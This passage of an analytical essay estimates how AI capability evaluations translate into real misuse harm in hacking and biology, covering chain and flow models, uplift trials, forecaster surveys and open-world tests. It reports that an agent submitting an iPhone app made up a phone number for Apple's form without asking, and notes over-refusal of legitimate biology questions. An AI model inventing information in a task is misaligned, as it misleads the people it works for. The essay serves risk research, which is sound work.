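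Current agents are much better at breaking in than at hiding, as Irregular found when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and watch for intruders, but a fix doesn't help until organizations install it.

Manual switches, offline backups and separate networks limit the damage even when nobody detects the attacker. AI can look for organizations that lack these defenses, but it can't remove a mechanical switch.

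### Whether slow adoption will delay the effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion, which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion occurs when firms adopt the tool widely. Innovation and diffusion may progress more slowly than invention.

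People and organizations take time to change their habits and learn to avoid a new product's risks. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish availability from use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan rightly warns that capability evaluations of a model don't tell us whether products built on it are useful (*AI as Normal Technology*, slides on the World Bank's website).

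*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay written in reply, accepts that institutions may be slow but argues that their slowness is evidence about institutions, not about AI. It compares AI with smartphones and social media, which spread in years rather than decades. It also objects that surveys of adults miss companies that use AI through their own software, and so probably miss some of the heaviest users.

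For misuse, it matters more that small criminal groups avoid most of what slows a hospital or an army. They have no procurement rules, don't ask a regulator for permission and don't worry about liability if an agent damages somebody's computers. They can also tolerate tools that are too unreliable for a bank. A thief might profit from an agent that fails nine times out of ten if each attempt is cheap and the failures don't lead to arrest.

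Criminals can skip much of the innovation stage as well. Those who use ARTEX, the free security-testing tool, don't have to turn a model into a useful product themselves. But they face other delays, because they have to hide, find people they can trust and replace accounts that developers ban.

Adoption-capacity theory supports both sides of this dispute, for different actors. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it predicts that large organizations will adopt AI slowly, which is bad for a hospital defending its network. But it predicts that gangs with little to reorganize will adopt AI quickly.

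AI agents could have a larger effect by replacing part of the organization. An attacker who can assign scouting, programming and data sorting to agents needs fewer recruits, less training and fewer managers. The attack then requires less organizational capital, so the attacker may succeed with what they already have.

The amount of organization needed to hack with AI agents seems to have fallen quickly. Horowitz judges how much organization an innovation requires by looking at its first user. In 2025, the first known large campaign by AI agents came from a suspected state group that had built its own software to coordinate them. By the second quarter of 2026, an attacker could build a team of agents from an ordinary coding chatbot in under six hours. The two operations had different goals, so the comparison is rough.

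Agents replace staff only in part, because someone still has to choose a worthwhile goal, notice when the agents are wrong and use what they obtain. No group is known to have used AI to develop a biological weapon, so we have no such organization to measure. The claim that agents can replace a weapons program's staff therefore rests on tests of separate skills, and the tests of physical work support it least.

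### Where cyber and biology differ most

The largest difference is how quickly and cheaply an attacker can learn from failure. An agent that tries a stolen password finds out within seconds whether it works. GPT-6.2 Astra could form a plan, fail, revise the plan and take over an entire test network in less than a day. Aum, by contrast, sprayed bacteria and toxins over Tokyo for years without finding out why its attacks failed. Even with robots and thousands of tests per round, the Ginkgo project took two months to complete the three rounds that produced its record.

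AI helps more with hacking partly because, once one agent has a working exploit, others can use it against thousands of organizations at almost no extra cost. Even a proven laboratory procedure requires materials and equipment each time, and it may fail when somebody repeats it elsewhere. AI will therefore most likely remove bottlenecks first for criminals who will accept any victim, and later for attackers who need to keep a particular network offline. The bottlenecks to biological weapons should take longer still to remove, unless the attacker already has most of the skills and access.

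The steps that follow an attacker's initial success, which often limited the harm from hacking, would give much less protection against a biological attack. A hacker may still have to find a buyer or keep defenders from restoring a system, but someone who releases a dangerous pathogen needs no buyer, and the deaths it causes can't be reversed. A contagious disease can also spread without further work by the attacker.

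Hacking also gives more warning than biology. Hundreds of reported cases show hackers moving from asking AI for advice to letting agents carry out attacks. A secret biological project might fail for years without leaving any public record and then succeed once, so an absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in hacking.

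## Turning an evaluation result into an estimate of harm

Estimating how much harm a better AI model would add requires knowing how the steps of an attack combine, as well as where the bottlenecks are. Two simple mathematical models with invented numbers can produce very different predictions from the same test result.

### A chain of steps

Suppose an attack has five steps, and failing at any of them ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, then

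P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where P is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds and each p is the chance of success at one step. Let the five chances be 50%, 10%, 40%, 50% and 20%. P is then 0.2%. If AI raises the second chance from 10% to 50%, P rises to 1%. A fivefold gain at one step has produced a fivefold gain overall, but 99 attempts in 100 still fail.

Improving any one step can raise P only so much, because no step's chance of success can exceed 100%. Perfecting a step that already works half the time, for example, can only double P. But gains at several steps multiply. If AI doubles the chances of success at the 10%, 40% and 20% steps, P rises eightfold to 1.6%, and an evaluator who tested only one of those steps would greatly underestimate the increase.

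The steps in a real attack are rarely independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current risk models assume independence without justifying it. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of success at each of three steps, while the other half are beginners with a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But skilled attackers complete all three steps 72.9% of the time and beginners 0.1%, so the overall success rate is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

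Modelers can include these links between steps, but the work grows quickly. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a strong practical reason to use models with few parts.

### A flow limited by its slowest step

Now suppose a criminal gang can select 10 suitable victims a month, break into five and collect payment from 20. The number of operations it completes is the smallest of the three:

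completed operations per month = min(10, 5, 20) = 5

Suppose AI raises the number of break-ins a gang can manage from five to 50, but the gang completes only 10 operations because it can't find more victims. Someone who saw the tenfold gain in a test and expected a tenfold rise in operations would predict 50, five times the actual number.

If AI later lets the gang select 40 victims a month, output rises to 20, and collecting payment becomes the limit. If the same help with selecting victims had come first, it would have made no difference, because the gang could break into only five. A capability that adds nothing today can matter a great deal once another one improves, and tests of one capability at a time will miss this.

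A tenfold gain at one step raises the final result tenfold in the chain model, provided the step began with a chance of success of 10% or less, but only doubles it in the flow model. The chain model better describes a single project that must get everything right, such as making a biological weapon. The flow model is better for a gang that attacks many victims and can tolerate failing with some of them. A full estimate usually needs both, with the flow model giving the number of attempts and the chain model giving the chance that each one works.

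The limits in the flow model also change over time. A gang with 40 unused break-ins a month has a strong reason to recruit people or automate its choice of victims. A test that overpredicts harm in the first months after an AI model's release may therefore be about right a year later.

### More attackers with a lower success rate

AI can also change who attacks. Suppose 100 skilled attackers each make one attempt a year and 10% succeed, which gives 10 successful attacks. If AI then leads 900 beginners to make one attempt each, and 2% succeed, there are 18 more. The number of successful attacks nearly triples, from 10 to 28, even though the average success rate falls from 10% to 2.8%.

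An uplift study can't detect whether AI leads more people to attempt attacks, because the researchers decide how many people take part. A security company that looked only at the share of attacks that succeed might even conclude that the danger was falling.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift, the rise in the chance that an attack succeeds, from volume uplift, the rise in the number of attacks. It adds target uplift, an attacker's new ability to go after larger or better-defended victims.

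### An estimate for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues combined the number of attacks with their chance of success to estimate harm from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they calculated

expected annual harm = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the average damage from a success. They split P into steps taken from a public catalogue of hacking tactics. To avoid simply assuming independence, they asked for the chance of each step given that the attacker had completed the one before.

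Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate them for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The experts estimated how each quantity would change if an AI model could solve progressively harder benchmark tasks. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert had to supply up to 50 sets of estimates for this scenario, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios.

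In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 increased expected harm. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. No single factor drove the increases across all scenarios, so a test of attack success alone would have missed much of the effect.

The figures are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The benchmark results they used for current AI are also more than a year old.

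Errors in such a calculation multiply along with the estimates. If five factors are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If all five errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 32. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore recommends simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each factor and multiplies them. This gives a range of possible harms instead of a single number.

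In this calculation, Murray and colleagues didn't model how defenders would respond, and they assumed that attackers could get past a model's safeguards. They also had little data on failed attacks, which neither attackers nor victims usually publicize. An average can obscure the risk of rare disasters, so they suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount.

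### What forecasters expected from the biology trial

There have been too few attacks with biological weapons to provide even rough starting figures. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial and to say how that result would change their view of the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

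The table gives the median prediction for the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups' median predictions were too high, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double, so the virologists' main mistake was overestimating beginners rather than AI. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

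The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

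Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, the median forecast probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore corresponded to roughly a doubling of the forecast risk. If half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks, the median forecast was 1.3%.

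It makes sense for the risk to rise less than the uplift, because a laboratory accident or an attack by an expert doesn't depend on what beginners can do. Suppose a share s of the original risk comes from people whose chance of success rises fivefold, and the rest stays the same. Then

0.3% × (1 − s + 5s) = 0.7%

which gives s = 1/3. The forecasters answered as if about a third of the danger came from people like those in the trial, although they may not have reasoned this way. A large uplift in a trial would also be a sign that AI was helping experts more, so the forecast isn't purely about beginners.

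These forecasts are opinions about an event that has never happened in this form, and nobody can check them soon. The forecasters agreed more closely in the second survey, after they had seen the result and each other's answers, but they could still be wrong.

They also forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat, which is easier to check. Both figures now look low, because newer models no longer give the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the DNA task. By the earlier rough calculation, better advice would have let about 10% of the original AI group complete the core tasks.

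### Larger and more realistic uplift studies

Estimating harm more accurately requires better measurements. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, mostly randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign AI access at random. The studies had a median of 110 participants. Whether that sample is large enough depends on the size of effect that matters.

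*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm, so a study should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. By a standard approximation, the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. To detect a rise from 5% to 25%, a study needs about 76 people in each group, which is almost exactly the size of Active Site's trial. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it needs about 715. A trial can therefore be large enough to find a fivefold uplift and far too small to find a doubling.

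When a study finds no significant difference, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. In the later pooled analysis of Active Site's trial, the plausible range for AI's effect on a typical task had an upper limit of about 2.6-fold. A fivefold uplift on such a task is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling remains possible. Reporting which effect sizes are plausible is much more useful than reporting that AI had no significant effect.

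The same paper measures uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

The ratio is easy to compare across studies but doesn't show the baseline success rate. U is 5 whether success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. It becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. In a small study, this warning could arise by chance. If none of 76 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

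Repeating studies would show how much their results vary. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift ratio of 2.1 for people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A later study of the same kind of task found a ratio of 1.5 for that model, which was not statistically significant. A developer with a threshold of 2 would have reached opposite conclusions about the model from these two studies.

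*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends testing the AI alone, as well as people with and without it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often beat novices who were using them. Such a gap suggests that uplift could grow without a new model, if people learn to use the existing one or somebody builds a better tool around it.

Realistic users matter in uplift evaluations, but researchers can't recruit terrorists. They rely instead on students or professionals, who have different motives and may give up sooner. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that someone who had never used AI might gain little from it at first but a lot after six months of practice. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with a model now with how well they will do after years of experience. A decision to release a model depends on both.

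An evaluation can also understate uplift if people in the comparison group, who are supposed to use only the internet, use a chatbot anyway. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where patients can't easily get the drug. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 30%, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate becomes 15%, and the measured uplift falls from threefold to twofold. To limit or detect this, researchers can block chatbot websites, lend participants restricted laptops, or let them admit afterward to using AI without penalty.

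A model can also change during a study. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until a study ends.

Whole tasks are the best guide to harm, but so few people finish them that the results are imprecise. Hong and colleagues recommend also measuring progress step by step, which in their trial revealed effects that overall success or failure did not. Even a complete task covers only one route to a weapon, so a null result doesn't rule out that AI helps with other routes.

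### The cost and delay of trials

METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million. LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, had a similar cost of $2.9 million, but developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would have been cheap. Finding people who could run the trial was harder than funding it, and four people worked on it for more than a year.

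While the trial ran, AI companies released four new frontier models. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't wait for an eight-week trial. METR proposes running trials about every six months and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on every model.

This works only if a company can correct a mistake. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An open-weight release therefore needs stronger evidence beforehand. METR also warns that safeguards take months to develop, so companies should build them before a trial shows they are needed.

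METR thinks a trial could underestimate real danger if participants are slow to learn how to use AI. Delays in publishing results make this problem worse. The models in Active Site's trial were more than a year old by the time the analysis of their bad advice appeared.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers instead give an AI agent one long real-world task and study what it does. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can show where a benchmark overstates or understates capability, because they include the mess of real work and let a person clear small obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA.

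In their own test, they asked an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the app, which was the easy part, the agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. It did all this in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The whole test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had responded.

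The researchers learned more from the agent's logs than from its success. The agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. It had also cut the cost of its checks from $35 an hour to $3 without being prompted. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

This kind of test could help assess misuse risk because it covers the administrative work between a technical success and actual harm. Researchers can't let an agent rob a real company, but they could test whether it can open accounts, hire a contractor or run a small, lawful business for a month. An agent that fails at these tasks would probably also struggle to turn stolen data into money.

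One success is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will sometimes succeed on its first try. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method is better for finding out what an agent can do than for ranking agents or estimating averages. They recommend recording every human intervention, publishing the logs and, where possible, reporting the success rate for a given budget.

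Cost can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent succeeds in half its attempts, which cost $1,000 each, and another succeeds in a tenth of its attempts, which cost $50 each. On average, the first costs $2,000 per success and the second costs $500. An attacker who can fail safely would choose the second, even though it ranks lower on a test that measures only success rate.

### Adding defenders to the test

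Failure is less safe when somebody is watching. If defenders have a constant chance d of catching an intruder in any hour, the chance of staying undetected for T hours is

(1 − d)ᵀ

This example uses an invented value of 5% for d and the median times from the UK's Zero Energy network test. GPT-6 Astra, which needed 42.6 hours, would escape detection about 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed 15.4 hours, would escape about 45% of the time. Both models succeeded in every completed run on the undefended network, so an evaluator could not see this difference from their success rates alone.

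Real defenders don't have the same chance of detecting an attack every hour, and a faster attack may be noisier. Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, during an attack and from month to month, whereas most risk models describe a single moment. A good test would therefore have people or AI systems defending the network, and would record when they noticed the attack, what they did and whether the attacker recovered. Testers would need to repeat it on several networks with defenders of different quality, because an attacker's chances against a hospital and a bank are very different.

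### Precaution or forecast

One objection is that evaluations were never meant to forecast harm, only to find out early whether a model could be dangerous, so that a developer can act before anyone gets hurt. Tests could do this well when models knew less than experts, because a low score was a good reason to rule out serious help with biology. As METR notes, models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so these tests can no longer clearly rule out such help.

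The argument for acting anyway is strongest when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose stricter safeguards would cost $50 million in lost use and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. They are worth having if the chance of the disaster without them is above

$50 million / $10 billion = 0.5%

A developer could then be right to act even if 199 out of 200 such alarms turned out to be false.

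But the calculation assumes the safeguards would work. If they prevented only one disaster in ten, the chance would have to be above 5%. Murray and colleagues make a related criticism of thresholds that trigger safeguards automatically. Without an estimate of the risk, nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

False alarms also do harm beyond lost revenue. When a model refuses biologists' legitimate questions, they lose a useful tool, and METR expects this to matter more as models get better at science. Restricting a model that is good at finding software flaws keeps it from some defenders as well as from attackers. If developers repeatedly announce dangers that never materialize, governments and the public may ignore a later warning that is correct. Paskov and colleagues warn that badly designed studies can cause either unnecessary restrictions or false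 confidence.

The same evidence can call for different estimates of harm, depending on whether the purpose is precaution or forecasting. According to Jackson and colleagues, someone setting a safety threshold may need cautious assumptions and an upper estimate of the risk, while someone choosing between protective measures may need only a rough idea of which would help most. For Active Site's trial, the best estimate is a modest benefit from AI, but a cautious developer should plan for the upper end of the estimated range. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

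Planning safeguards and comparing AI with other dangers call for different estimates of harm. An upper estimate is a good reason to prepare safeguards, but because it exaggerates the harm we should expect, comparisons should use a best estimate. That best estimate is still a poor reason to relax when being wrong could kill many people. A developer could publish both, along with the assumptions that separate them. Safeguards also differ in how much they burden users, so the upper estimate could justify light ones such as monitoring, while a ban on useful work would need evidence that the harm is likely.

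### Checking tests against real incidents

Insurers can test a flood risk model against records of past floods. Researchers could similarly test a cyberattack risk model by feeding it last year's AI evaluation scores and comparing its predictions with what happened. They could also publish predictions before a new AI model comes out, such as how many small firms will report cyber break-ins over the next six months, and check them afterward.

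Such data could help us choose between the chain and the flow. If exploits become ten times cheaper and successful attacks rise about tenfold, attackers probably had few other limits. If attacks double and then level off, something else is limiting them, and investigators can look for it. The data would also show whether newcomers are making more attempts but succeeding less often.

The comparison requires better records than exist now, since counts of published incidents also rise when companies report more of them. Jackson and colleagues add that sources disagree widely about the damage from an attack, and that public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped anyone exploit them. A useful record would include:

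- failed attempts as well as successful ones
- which steps AI carried out and which steps people did
- how long the attack took and when the defenders noticed it
- what the victim lost and what the attacker gained

No single organization has all of this. If AI developers, victims and the victims' security companies matched their records confidentially, researchers could estimate how often an attempt that looks dangerous in a chat log leads to a real loss. That would be the most direct check on whether a capability test predicts harm, though it would still miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

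As attackers adopt AI for routine work, it is also becoming harder to find similar attacks made without AI to use as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only by experiment. Data from attacks in the next year or two could therefore be more useful than data from later attacks.

Researchers can't use incidents to calibrate the tests for biological disasters in the same way. If an outbreak had a 0.3% chance of happening each year, we would expect one about every 333 years, and if the chance were 0.7%, about every 143 years. Decades without an outbreak would hardly help us tell which figure was right. Researchers can instead check smaller parts of the estimate, such as how many beginners complete a laboratory task or how often companies that make DNA catch a suspicious order. Estimates of how many people would try to cause such an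 outbreak will still depend largely on judgment.
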